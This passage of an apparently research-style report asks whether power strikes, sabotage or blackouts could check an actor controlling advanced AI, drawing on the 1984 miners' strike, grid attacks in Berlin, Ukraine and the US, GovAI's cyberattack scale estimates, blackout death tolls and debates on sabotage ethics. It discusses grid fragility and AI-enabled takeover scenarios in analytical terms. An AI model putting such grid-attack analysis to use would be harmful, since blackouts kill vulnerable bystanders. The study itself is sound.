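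The miners' strike over pit closures began in March 1984 and lasted 51 weeks, with no restrictions on electricity supplies. The government would not have won on its coal stocks alone. David Metz, who worked in the Department of Energy at the time, writes in History Today's *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost* that power stations held 23 million tonnes of coal when the strike began. With no further deliveries, and with more use of oil and nuclear power, that could have kept the lights on for about six months. The government's bargaining position would have been strong for only about three of those months, because the government would have had to ration electricity well before the coal ran out, and everyone could have watched the stocks shrink.

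Deliveries from mines that kept working made the difference. If S is the stock of coal, b the amount burned each week and d the amount delivered each week, the stock lasts

T = S / (b − d)

weeks, as long as b is greater than d. Metz's figure of six months implies that b was about 885,000 tonnes. The next table uses that rate and the weekly deliveries he reports, and applies each to the whole March stock.

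| Weekly deliveries of coal | How long 23 million tonnes would last |
|---|---|
| None | 26 weeks |
| 300,000 tonnes (early April 1984) | 39 weeks |
| 450,000 tonnes (end of May) | 53 weeks |
| 650,000 tonnes (September) | 98 weeks |

This calculation is rough, because Britain burned more coal in winter and the last of a power station's stock is harder to use. But it shows why a partial strike is weaker than a complete one. Deliveries that covered about half the weekly need doubled the time the government could hold out, and covering about three-quarters almost quadrupled it. The same arithmetic applies to a data centre that runs on stored fuel and still receives some deliveries.

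The coal kept coming because the miners were divided. The union never held a national ballot, and in Nottinghamshire, one of the largest coalfields, 73 per cent voted against striking. About 60 of the 170 mines were working to some degree at the end of March. Ministers had tried to keep miners in the Midlands content, but Vinen finds that nobody in government foresaw a split on this scale.

Police also kept the working mines open. A government review written in May 1985 concluded that if the government had lost that first battle, "the rest would have been academic", Jones reports in *Arthur Scargill would have won if Margaret Thatcher hadn't sent an extra 7,000 police officers to the coalfields*. The power workers mattered too. Their union leaders privately feared that a victory for the miners' left-wing leadership would undermine their own position, according to Jones in *Elaborate subterfuge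 in power stations kept lights on during miners' strike*.

The miners went back to work in March 1985 without a settlement. Metz thinks a united strike that began in autumn would have won, although it would only have delayed the industry's decline. The miners' earlier victories had shown the government where it was vulnerable and given it a motive to pay for protection. An actor that controlled advanced AI would presumably learn the same lesson from the first successful interruption, if it hadn't already learned it from history.

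### Sabotage in South Africa and Peru

Attacks on power supply have a much poorer record of winning concessions. During the Arab revolt of 1936–39 in Palestine, rebels repeatedly damaged an oil pipeline from Iraq. Britain lacked the forces to protect the pipeline, so it armed Jewish settlers to help guard it. According to Mitchell, this force became the core of the army that later fought for Israel. Britain did restrict Jewish immigration in 1939, one of the rebels' main demands, but the wider revolt and the approach of war in Europe explain that decision better than the loss of oil.

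In South Africa, uMkhonto we Sizwe, the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), began a sabotage campaign in December 1961 that included attacks on electricity supply. Nelson Mandela said at his trial in 1964 that damage to the economy would scare away foreign capital and, in the long run, make white voters reconsider. He said that avoiding deaths would leave some hope for relations between the races afterwards. The state responded with detention without trial, and by the middle of 1964 most of the campaign's leaders were in prison or exile.

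The ANC returned to sabotage in the late 1970s, and in the early 1980s it attacked fuel plants and an unfinished nuclear power station. Historians generally credit these attacks with raising the ANC's standing among black South Africans, not with crippling the economy or the state. The government opened negotiations in 1990 after years of township revolts, strikes, sanctions and the withdrawal of foreign loans. The end of the Cold War also removed its fear of Soviet influence. Sabotage may have helped keep the movement alive until the negotiations began, but it is hard to find a concession that the government made to keep the electricity on.

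Peru's Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency that began its war in 1980, repeatedly blacked out Lima over the following decade. It wanted to destroy the state and had no interest in bargaining, so the government could offer nothing to make the attacks stop. The blackouts spread fear, made the government look weak, and helped create public support for harsh rule. When President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress and took emergency powers in April 1992, most Peruvians approved. Police captured the insurgents' leader, Abimael Guzmán, that September, and the movement declined quickly. Peru's truth commission later estimated that about 69,000 people had died in the conflict and held Shining Path responsible for the largest share.

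The movements in South Africa and Peru differed greatly, both morally and politically. South Africa's government denied most of the population the vote, while Peru's government was elected and Shining Path massacred villagers. Yet in both countries, the state could use attacks on infrastructure to justify extending its powers long before the attacks gave it a reason to concede.

### Bombing an enemy's electricity supply

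States can do far more damage than insurgents, so wartime bombing is a stronger test of whether blackouts can coerce a government. Major Thomas Griffith of the US Air Force reviewed the history in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994). He identified four aims behind such attacks: to lower civilian morale, to put pressure on political leaders, to hamper military operations and to reduce war production. He found only the last aim sound, and only in a long war of attrition against a self-sufficient country with no outside help. He advised the United States not to attack national power systems in the near future, because the military benefit was small and the harm to civilians could turn opinion against the attacker.

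The political scientist Robert Pape reached a similar conclusion about bombing in general in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He expressed a government's reasons for holding out as

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

where R is the value of resisting, B is what the government hopes to gain by it and p(B) is the chance of gaining it. C is the cost of resisting and p(C) is the chance of suffering that cost. The government should give way when R falls below zero. An attacker can try to raise C by punishing civilians, or try to lower p(B) by making the government's military plan fail. Pape argued that punishment with conventional bombs rarely works, because modern states can endure great suffering when they think vital interests are at stake. Coercion succeeds, in his view, when leaders see that they cannot get what they are fighting for.

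In Pape's terms, cutting off electricity to a city punishes its people, while cutting off the compute that an actor needs to hold power could make the actor's plan fail. The second would fit the cases in which Pape thinks coercion works, but only if it reached the uses of AI that the actor would give up last.

The best evidence against Griffith and Pape is Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo in 1999. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, and its attacks on the power system left much of the country without electricity. Some analysts believe that damage to infrastructure, and the prospect of much more, persuaded President Slobodan Milošević to settle. Others emphasise Russia's withdrawal of support and the growing possibility of a ground invasion. All these pressures increased in the same few weeks, so Kosovo does not show that blackouts alone would have been enough.

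Russia began attacking Ukraine's grid in earnest in October 2022, and the Kremlin's spokesman suggested that Ukraine could end its people's suffering by meeting Russia's terms, according to the Belarusian news outlet Zerkalo. In a survey later that October, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 86 per cent of Ukrainians wanted to continue armed resistance even if the shelling of their cities went on, while 10 per cent wanted negotiations to stop the shelling even if that meant making concessions. Emerging Europe reported analysts' view that people who suffer blackouts direct their anger mainly at whoever caused them, and that no bombing campaign is known to have forced a surrender by cutting off electricity.

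Gallup later found that the share of Ukrainians who wanted to fight until victory had fallen from 73 per cent in 2022 to 24 per cent in July 2025, while the share who wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible had risen from 22 to 69 per cent. The blackouts may have contributed to this change, but so may the casualties, the stalemate at the front and doubts about American support, and these surveys cannot separate the causes. Wanting negotiations also does not mean accepting Russia's terms. The early polls are stronger evidence against a quick collapse of morale than against a slow effect over several winters.

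### Why strikes have worked better than sabotage

The broadest comparison of peaceful and violent resistance also favours nonviolent refusal, although it does not measure the effect of blackouts. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2009) studied 323 campaigns to overthrow a government or free a territory between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth, who had expected violence to prove more effective, examined nearly 160 variables, including the participants and the capacity of the state, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019).

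One explanation is the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign in the data had about 200,000, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) argue that broad support helps separate a regime from its main sources of power. A regime depends on officials, soldiers and workers, and a large peaceful movement is more likely to include their relatives and neighbours.

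Critics have questioned whether nonviolence caused the difference. People may choose peaceful methods where they already expect to win, and take up arms where peaceful protest has failed or the state has made it impossible. The ANC turned to sabotage only after police killed 69 people at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the organisation. Levine, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, notes that the advantage remained when the study held other influences constant. But researchers can hold constant only what they can measure, and organisers' private judgement of their chances is hard to measure.

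Other critics object to the way the study sorts campaigns. Many movements that it counts as nonviolent included riots or had armed allies, and in a large campaign it is hard to know which part persuaded the government. In the Ulster strike, for example, workers withheld their labour peacefully while paramilitaries kept other people from going to work. Chenoweth has also found that success rates have fallen. After 2010 fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, though violent campaigns did even worse.

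These findings do not separate energy strikes from marches, boycotts and other protests. The British miners' disputes fall outside the study's definition, because their demands concerned pay and pit closures. The study supports the general idea that mass refusal can restrain rulers, but the evidence about energy comes from a few famous strikes. People remember those strikes partly for their dramatic effects and have forgotten many stoppages that achieved nothing.

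Those strikes do show why refusing to work is a better bargaining tactic than destroying equipment. Power workers can usually restore the supply within hours or days of a settlement, so a government that gives way gets something in return. If saboteurs have destroyed equipment, repairs may take months even after the government concedes. The government can gain only an end to the attacks, which a secret group like the one that blacked out part of Berlin in 2026 may be unable to promise.

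The difference has exceptions. In 1920 German union leaders could not get all the strikers back to work after Kapp had gone, and in 1974 a strike committee that included paramilitaries managed its threats skillfully.

A power station strike, like sabotage, takes so few people that it does not prove public support. In the first days of the strike in Northern Ireland, the staff of a few stations did more to stop the economy than the thousands of workers who later joined them, and the region's nationalists lost their electricity along with everyone else. German workers used the same kind of leverage to save an elected government. As long as power stations need human operators, which side benefits depends on who those operators are and what they believe.

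Most of the governments that gave way were also fairly easy to pressure. Heath had to face voters, and Faulkner resigned when he lost the support of his own community and London refused to negotiate. Neither would have ordered troops to shoot the strikers. Only Kapp had seized power by force, and he had held Berlin for less than a week, while the civil service ignored him and the central bank refused him money. A controlling actor that no longer faced elections or needed officials would be much harder to pressure than any of them.

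## How much disruption have attacks on power grids caused?

Outside wars and insurgencies, attacks on power grids have typically cut off tens or hundreds of thousands of customers for hours or a few days. One of the longest blackouts followed an attack in Berlin in January 2026. The people who claimed responsibility cited AI's electricity use as one of their reasons. The attack is probably the closest anyone has come to testing sabotage as a check on AI, although most of the customers who lost power were households.

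### Four days without power in Berlin

An attack on the electricity network blacked out part of south-west Berlin at about six in the morning on Saturday 3 January 2026. About 45,000 households, home to more than 100,000 people, and 2,200 businesses lost power, according to *Resilienz in Berlin* (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues), the report of an expert commission that the mayor set up afterwards. The weather was freezing, and many homes also lost heating and hot water.

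Power returned in stages. Roughly 10,000 households and 300 businesses had it back within 24 hours, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. CBS News' *Berlin mayor calls left-wing arson attack behind massive power outage terrorism* reported that about 30,000 households were still without power on Monday, and that the grid operator did not expect to reconnect everyone before Thursday. Engineers reconnected the last customers late on Wednesday morning. According to the operator's statement, Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026), the outage lasted around 100 hours and was the city's longest since the Second World War.

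The average Berlin household went without electricity for only 8.6 minutes in 2024. The blackout affected about 3 per cent of the city's population. If all of those people had lost power for the full 100 hours, the average across the city would have been three hours per person, about 21 times the 2024 figure.

*Lehren aus dem Blackout in Berlin (2)*, the city government's reply to questions from the Green politician Franco (2026), reports that the blackout hit four hospitals and 74 care facilities. The grid operator rerouted electricity to two of the hospitals on the first evening, and all four had power again by the next morning. Some care facilities did not get power back until late on Monday. Emergency services set up 75 generators and made 136 journeys to take people to hospitals, care homes and other shelter. Up to 87 mobile phone masts failed at some point, though not all at once.

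Fuel and generators both ran short. At one clinic, 1,800 litres of diesel lasted about 20 hours, so getting through the whole blackout would have taken five deliveries of that size. Nobody had planned the deliveries, and at first each organisation fetched its own fuel.

The commission also found that a little preparation would have spared people much of the discomfort. Gas and district heating still reached almost every building, but heating systems could not run without electricity for ignition or for the circulation pump, which needs only 20 to 30 watts. About 95 per cent of the city's solar installations cannot work without the grid, so they could not power their owners' homes during the outage.

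Nobody knows what the blackout cost. Broemme and colleagues recorded no injuries and said the material damage could not be quantified. The city does not count firms that had to stop production, according to a government answer published by Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus. Police worked almost 59,000 hours on the blackout and its aftermath. They dealt with 1,015 incidents in the area during the first four days, compared with 669 and 617 in two similar periods before and after.

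### Who was responsible?

A statement in the name of the Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility for the attack. People using that name or similar ones have claimed sabotage in and around Berlin since 2011. According to Computer Weekly, the statement described the group's targets as the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI, which it blamed for environmental damage and more authoritarian government. It also said the group had picked wealthy districts to "cut the juice to the ruling class".

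In the statement, the group apologised to poorer residents but expressed little sympathy for villa owners. In a second statement, on 8 January, it said that it regretted the effect on ordinary Berliners and would have chosen a warmer time of year had it known the consequences. Neither Computer Weekly nor CBS News mentions a specific demand that a mayor, a utility or an AI company could have met.

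Police considered the first statement credible, but there were doubts about who had written it. Franziska Giffey, the city's senator for economic affairs and energy, asked whether left-wing activists had acted out of ideology or whether there was more behind the attack. A third statement then appeared from people who said they belonged to the original group of 2011. Almost anyone could sign a statement with the Vulkangruppe's name. The authorities believe the group has no central organisation, and by January 2026 they had never identified or arrested a member.

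Federal prosecutors confirmed on 6 January that they had opened a terrorism investigation. They offered a reward of €1 million for four weeks and received several hundred tips. On 16 July, Koch-Klaucke (2026), in *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*, concluded that investigators still knew little, basing this largely on the Federal Criminal Police Office's refusal to answer questions about the case. Four days later, Mandurino (2026), in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, relayed a report by the newspaper Welt am Sonntag that the same office had identified suspects, whom Mandurino described as left-wing extremists. The report gave no names and mentioned no arrests.

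Investigators also have suspects for an earlier attack, which cut power to nearly 50,000 customers in south-east Berlin in September 2025. The blackout lasted about 60 hours, and Mandurino puts the damage at up to €70 million. Police searched 17 homes and other premises in March 2026, and four people aged 28 to 36 are contesting the seizure of their phones and other equipment. All four were still under investigation a year after the attack, according to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026).

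The January attack did the clearest political damage to Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, who had called it terrorism. Critics attacked his handling of the crisis for months, and in July he gave up his place as his party's lead candidate in the coming city election. The blackout put pressure on a politician, but over how he had looked after residents. It also led the city to prepare for something worse. The commission wants essential services to be able to run on their own for ten days by 2029.

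### Did the attack affect any AI developer?

There is no public evidence that any AI developer lost power or had to stop work. The city did not count production stoppages, so a small AI firm in the area could have lost a few days of work without any public record of it. But a blackout in one district of Berlin would not interrupt the big developers, whose data centres are mostly in the United States.

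An earlier attack in the group's name, in March 2024, did temporarily halt production at Tesla's car factory outside Berlin. Two months later the local council approved a smaller expansion of the site than Tesla had first proposed. Residents' vote against the original plan in February, before the attack, seems to explain the change better than the sabotage does.

### Marzahn and other attacks in late 2026

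The next attack in Berlin caused far less disruption. In the early hours of 5 October 2026, 19 businesses in a commercial park in the Marzahn district lost grid power. An emergency generator was supplying them by about nine that morning (Steinmüller 2026, *„Kinder des Zorns“ bekennt sich zu Brandstiftung in Marzahn*).

A previously unknown group called Kinder des Zorns, or Children of Wrath, said it had wanted to stop work at technology companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. Berliner Morgenpost's *Starkstromkabel in Marzahn in Brand gesetzt* reported that investigators regarded the claim as authentic. Ten days after the attack, the investigation was still open, and dpa-AFX's *Berlin* (2026) mentioned no arrests. Unlike the attackers in January, the group limited the harm to businesses, but it interrupted them for only about five hours.

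German police have had more success elsewhere, arresting a 48-year-old man in September 2026 who had claimed several attacks on the grid. Federal prosecutors took over the case because of its importance, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesanwaltschaft übernimmt Ermittlungen zu Strom-Sabotage* (2026), which also reported the arrest. In one letter claiming the attacks, the writer called generating electricity from fossil fuels a crime. In November, about 20,000 households in the Austrian city of Linz briefly lost power. dpa-AFX's *Österreichs Staatsschutz ermittelt nach Stromausfall* (2026) reported that police suspected deliberate damage but had no leads on who had caused it.

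### How Berlin compares with earlier attacks

Besides the attacks that caused the blackouts in Berlin, there have been a handful of well-known attacks on power grids in the United States and Ukraine. The table leaves out wartime bombing, which has done much greater damage.

| Attack | Customers who lost power | Time without power | Cost | Arrests or charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Practically none | Repairs took 27 days, but supply continued | More than $15 million in damage | No known arrests |
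| Western Ukraine, December 2015 (cyberattack) | About 225,000 | 1 to 6 hours | No reliable total | US charges against Russian officers in 2020 |
| Kyiv, Ukraine, December 2016 (cyberattack) | About a fifth of the city's demand | About an hour | No reliable total | Covered by the same US charges |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | About 45,000 | Up to four days | No official total | No arrests in the first two years |
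| South-east Berlin, September 2025 | Nearly 50,000 | About 60 hours | Up to €70 million | Four suspects, no reported arrests |
| South-west Berlin, January 2026 | About 47,000 | About 100 hours | No total; the commission considered the damage unquantifiable | Unnamed suspects, no reported arrests |
| Marzahn, Berlin, October 2026 | 19 businesses | About 5 hours | No published figure | No reported arrests |

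Attacks that do more damage don't always cause more disruption. The Metcalf attack destroyed millions of dollars' worth of equipment, but the utility rerouted electricity and customers barely noticed. The 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine cut off more customers than any of the other attacks for which there is a count, but crews restored power within hours by operating equipment by hand. The attacks in Moore County and Berlin cut off fewer people for much longer, because engineers had to repair or bypass damaged equipment.

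Most of these attackers have avoided trial by acting in secret, but secrecy also makes it hard to bargain with them. Nobody has credibly claimed the Metcalf or Moore County attacks, so even their motives are uncertain. Russia denied responsibility for the cyberattacks on Ukraine. None of the attacks in the table is known to have won a concession.

### Why a huge blackout can end within a day

Accidents have cut off far more people than any of these attacks. On 14 August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving about 50 million people without electricity. Many had it back within hours and most within two days, although some American customers waited up to four days and Ontario rationed power for longer. American and Canadian investigators cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. On 28 April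 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Portugal's transmission grid was working again by about midnight, and almost all Spanish customers had electricity by the next morning.

Both blackouts were *cascades*, in which one failure causes others. Power stations and lines have automatic equipment that disconnects them when voltage, frequency or current leaves a safe range. Each disconnection puts more strain on the rest of the grid, which can trigger further disconnections and quickly black out a whole region.

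The same equipment can also make recovery quick, because it switches machines off before they suffer serious damage, and most of them can start again once the grid is stable. Some power stations, often hydroelectric ones, can start without outside electricity. Engineers use them to supply a small area, add customers and other power stations gradually, and then join the areas together. They can also use power from neighbouring grids, as Spain did from France and Morocco in 2025. In 2003, parts of New York and Ontario kept their power while cut off from the rest of the grid, and engineers could rebuild the rest from there.

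The number of people who lose power is a poor predictor of how long they will wait to get it back. In January 2026, about 100,000 people in Berlin lost power, and the last of them waited 100 hours while the grid operator repaired damaged equipment in the middle of winter. In 2025, about 55 million people on the Iberian Peninsula lost power, and nearly all of them had it back in less than a day.

### How large would a $100 billion attack have to be?

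One way to compare blackouts is to multiply the number of people affected by the time they spend without power:

E = N × t

where N is the number of people, t is the average time in days, and E is the disruption in person-days. The measure ignores the fact that a fourth day without heating is worse than the first, but it gives a sense of scale.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that an AI-assisted cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage to the American economy. That would be about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

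A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The times in the next table are illustrative averages, except Berlin's, which is an upper limit. The Ukrainian figure assumes 2.5 people per customer.

| Blackout | People | Time | Person-days | How many times larger GovAI's scenario is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 560,000 | 3 hours | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| Berlin, January 2026 | 100,000 | 100 hours | 420,000 | 1,700 |
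| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 55 million | 12 hours | 28 million | 25 |
| North America, 2003 | 50 million | 1 day | 50 million | 14 |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million | 1 |

The scenario looks less far-fetched when compared with the largest accidental blackouts than with the cyberattacks. Those blackouts were on roughly the same scale, but none lasted close to a week.

GovAI's numbers imply a cost of about $143 per person per day. This is at least plausible, since the estimates for 2003 range from about $80 to $200 in the prices of the time. At $143, the January blackout in Berlin would have cost up to $60 million, though the actual cost could be much higher or lower because it happened in another country and in winter. The previous September's blackout hit a technology park and cost an estimated €70 million at most, which suggests that the cost depends heavily on which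 businesses lose power.

GovAI judges that the main obstacle to a $100 billion attack is coordinating many different skills on a very large scale, rather than any single technical problem. Leading states may already have the operational capacity to do this, but the prospect of retaliation or a wider war gives them strong reasons not to use it outside a conflict.

GovAI also thinks that AI good enough to let less skilled attackers do $100 billion of damage to the grid would probably create worse dangers in other fields. An attack doing $10 billion of damage appears considerably easier, and GovAI suggests it as a more useful warning threshold for AI developers. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion is 70 million person-days, which is somewhat more than the 2003 blackout caused and far more than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

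### Are power grids fragile or resilient?

People who consider grids fragile can point to how quickly failures spread through them. In January 2015, an attack that officials blamed on separatist rebels left about 140 million people in Pakistan without power. Pakistan's grid was already short of electricity, and much of the supply returned within a day, but the case shows that an attack can cause a very large blackout.

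Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior American energy official, argues that expanding the grid to supply AI is giving adversaries more to attack. McDonnell (2026) reported the remark in March in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* and added that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach. Growth may also bring new equipment and spare capacity, so a larger grid is not necessarily weaker.

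A shortage of transformers is a more serious worry, because new ones are slow to arrive and utilities cannot keep a spare for every large one. If an attack or natural disaster damaged many at once, engineers might restore power to most customers quickly but still have to ration electricity for months.

Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes a scenario by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and the University of Cambridge in which hackers cut power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. The scenario helps insurers imagine an extreme loss and is not a forecast. The losses could reach $1 trillion, ten times the damage in GovAI's scenario for a similar number of people. Such estimates depend greatly on how long repairs take and how much economic harm they include.

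The case that power grids are resilient rests on how engineers have responded to attacks. They rerouted power around the damage at Metcalf, restored power in western Ukraine by hand and repaired the damage in Berlin within days. Ukraine's grid has faced a much harder test since 2022, as Russia has bombed it repeatedly and destroyed a large share of the country's generating capacity. Ukrainians have endured long and dangerous power cuts, but repair crews, imported equipment and electricity from neighbouring countries have kept the system from collapsing permanently.

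Broemme and colleagues warn against taking too much reassurance from Berlin's recovery. The January blackout covered less than 5 per cent of the city's area, and generators and crews could come from elsewhere in Germany, but it still pushed the emergency services to their limits. A citywide blackout would leave fewer places able to help, and the commission does not think anyone can predict the effects by scaling up those of the January blackout.

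It seems that a fault in a power grid can spread a long way, but that most customers get their power back soon. Leverage over an actor who controls advanced AI depends more on how quickly power returns than on how far the fault spreads. A hundred hours without the grid would outlast the fuel that many data centres keep on site, and Berlin's experience suggests that fuel deliveries can be unreliable in a wider emergency. But even a data centre with no backup power would lose only about four days of a training run that typically takes two months. To keep an actor's AI switched off for months, opponents would have to prevent recovery in many places at once. If GovAI is right about how much organisation this takes, few groups other than powerful states could do it.

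## Who is harmed by a blackout, and can causing one be justified?

Officials often attribute far too few deaths to a blackout. New York City's health department attributed six deaths to the blackout of August 2003, most from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, looked for additional deaths by modelling deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005. Their model estimated how many people would normally have died on the two days of the blackout, given the weather, season and day of the week.

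Anderson and Bell found about 90 extra deaths. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from other causes rose by 25 per cent (95% confidence interval 12 to 41 per cent). Accidents accounted for only 12 of the 90, and heart and circulatory conditions for 38. The loss of power is the most likely cause, because the weather was hot but not a heatwave, and the model adjusted for temperature. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, which suggests that not all the victims would have died within days anyway.

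The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 happened in mild weather, so heat or cold is less likely to explain any extra deaths. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without it. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted over the day of the blackout and the two days after it, compared with seven in the official count. The true figure could plausibly be from 28 to 300. Spain had no clear excess over the whole week, perhaps because some of the dead were so frail that they lost only a few days of life. Portugal had no clear excess at all. In an earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain, with a range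 that included zero.

### Separating lost power from cold and storms

In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without reliable electricity for several days. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, but that count does not show how many of the victims would have lived if the power had stayed on.

Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, compared death rates in nursing homes that went through the same storm. About 8,500 long-stay residents lived in homes that reported losing power or water, and about 37,000 in homes that did not. Death rates were falling in both groups, mainly because of COVID-19 vaccines, but they fell less in the homes that reported losing power or water. The difference was 0.13 percentage points a week, or about 40 deaths over the four weeks of the comparison.

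Homes that lost only power showed no significant increase in deaths, while in homes that lost both power and water the increase was 0.60 percentage points. The comparison left out the week of the storm and the week after it, so it misses deaths during the outage itself. But a similar study of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, found that mortality was roughly 25 per cent higher within a week in homes that lost power, and about 10 per cent higher within a month.

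Puerto Rico had a far longer blackout after Hurricane Maria in September 2017. Restoring power to most residents took more than 200 days, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. The official death toll was 64 until a study for the Puerto Rican government raised it to 2,975. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* cites a later review that put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 by early spring 2018. These estimates compare actual deaths with the number expected, which depends on how many people had left the island, because a smaller population should have had fewer deaths.

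Nobody can say how many of these people died for lack of electricity, because the hurricane also flooded homes, damaged roads and interrupted water and sanitation for about half of residents. But the blackout clearly made medical care worse. A month after the storm, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power restored, and dialysis centres seem to have run short of generator fuel.

The blackouts in New York and Spain allow a rough estimate of deaths per person-day without power. New York had 90 extra deaths among about 8 million people in roughly a day, or 11 per million person-days. If Spain's 45 million mainland residents lost power for half a day on average, its rate was about 7 per million. At those rates, GovAI's scenario of 700 million person-days would kill 5,000 to 8,000 people. The toll would probably be higher, because fuel, water and medicine would run short during a week without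 power. The same rates imply three to five deaths from the January blackout in Berlin. The city's commission recorded no injuries, but so few extra deaths would be almost impossible to detect in mortality statistics.

### Who suffers first, and who gets help first

People who depend on electrical medical equipment at home can be in danger within hours of losing power. In New York, 7.6 per cent of households include someone who uses such equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. The share approaches 17 per cent in some neighbourhoods and tends to be higher in poorer ones. Prezant, Clair and colleagues' *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout* reports that failed respiratory devices sent many people to hospital during that blackout.

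Old people are also at high risk. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the estimated excess deaths in Spain, partly because there are more women than men of that age. In tall buildings, a blackout can stop the lifts and the pumps that supply water to the upper floors, which strands people who cannot manage the stairs. Carbon monoxide and fires from improvised heating, lighting or generators caused four of the eight officially reported deaths in Spain and Portugal.

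The evidence on poverty is less consistent. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear link between a Spanish region's income and its excess deaths, though regional averages can hide large differences between neighbours. Richer households can still protect themselves more easily by paying for a generator or a hotel.

After a blackout, utilities usually repair the main lines first, then restore power to hospitals and water supplies, and then make the repairs that reconnect the most customers. This helps the most people quickly, but it leaves isolated households until last. Some older people with disabilities in Puerto Rico reported waiting six to nine months for electricity, according to *Assessing the Emergency Response Role of Community-Based Organizations*.

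A data centre with generators can keep running long after the battery in a patient's medical equipment at home has run out. If the actor controlling the AI also governed the country, it could give its own sites priority for fuel and repairs. The blackout would first harm the people with the least influence over that actor.

### The case for destroying property

Andreas Malm, a climate activist who teaches at Lund University in Sweden, is the best-known recent defender of sabotage. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), he argues that the climate movement should be willing to destroy machines that emit carbon, but should not harm people. The journalist George Monbiot objected that activists should be confident such tactics will work before they use them. *In Defense of Sabotage* (Malm 2023) replies that resistance rarely begins with that confidence. The enslaved people who planned the Haitian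 uprising in 1791 could not have known they would win. Malm thinks it is enough to know that existing methods have fallen short and to have reason to believe escalation could help.

Malm would target property, such as private jets, whose loss does not hurt "people at the bottom of the pile". A citywide blackout would hurt them. Even if his argument holds for luxury goods, it does not justify cutting off electricity to people who need it to breathe.

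Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, defends some sabotage by analogy with self-defence. If Bob attacks you and is about to break your arm, you may break his finger to stop him. Bob has made himself *liable* to that harm, meaning you do not wrong him by inflicting it. Arridge argues that companies which culpably and wrongly cause severe climate damage make themselves liable in the same way. Their victims, or others acting on the victims' behalf, then have a moral reason to destroy the companies' property, provided that doing so is effective and proportionate.

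Other reasons can outweigh that one. In Arridge's example, breaking Bob's finger would probably be wrong if it caused a bystander enormous harm. An actor that used AI to seize a country might be as liable as Bob, but the residents of a blacked-out city would be bystanders.

### What Malm's critics say

Daily Maverick's *The ethics of eco-sabotage* (2021) asked several philosophers about Malm's proposal. David Benatar of the University of Cape Town thought there was a strong presumption against violence and, in democracies, against breaking the law. He thought destroying power stations could harm people's wellbeing and harden the attitudes of those who doubted the cause. Darrel Moellendorf of Goethe University in Frankfurt asked whether sabotage would help build a mass democratic movement. He considered it symbolic violence if it only delayed a pipeline, and he worried that it would make protest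 more dangerous for everyone else.

Michaela Weiffenbach, a doctoral researcher in environmental ethics, objected that saboteurs act on their own idea of what is good for others without first getting their consent. She accepted that good enough consequences might still justify some sabotage. The lack of consent matters more in a blackout, because the public has to live through it.

Another critic, Scheuerman, argues in *How Not to Defend Blowing Up a Pipeline* that Malm undervalues civil disobedience and drifts towards authoritarian answers to the climate crisis. People who practise civil disobedience traditionally break the law openly and accept the penalty, which lets the public judge what they did. Secret saboteurs avoid that judgement. Malm answers that activists who destroyed property and then waited for the police would soon all be in prison.

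Much of this disagreement is about when lawful methods have failed. Malm can point to decades of protest during which emissions continued. But losing a vote is different from having no vote, and a group that treats every defeat as proof that democracy is closed to it could justify sabotage for almost any cause. In a working democracy, opponents of an AI company can still go to court, strike, refuse permits or elect a different government.

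### Would a citywide blackout pass the just-war tests?

Just-war theory is a tradition of thought about when it is right to go to war and how people may fight. Philosophers often also apply its tests to political violence, and four of those tests bear on blackouts.

*Discrimination* forbids attackers to aim harm at people who are not liable to it, but allows some harm to them as a side effect. A blackout meant to make residents suffer until the government gives way therefore fails the test, however good the cause. If the saboteurs want only to stop a data centre, the harm to residents is a side effect and might be permissible. But a data centre with backup power may keep running through the blackout, in which case most of the pressure would have to come from the suffering of residents.

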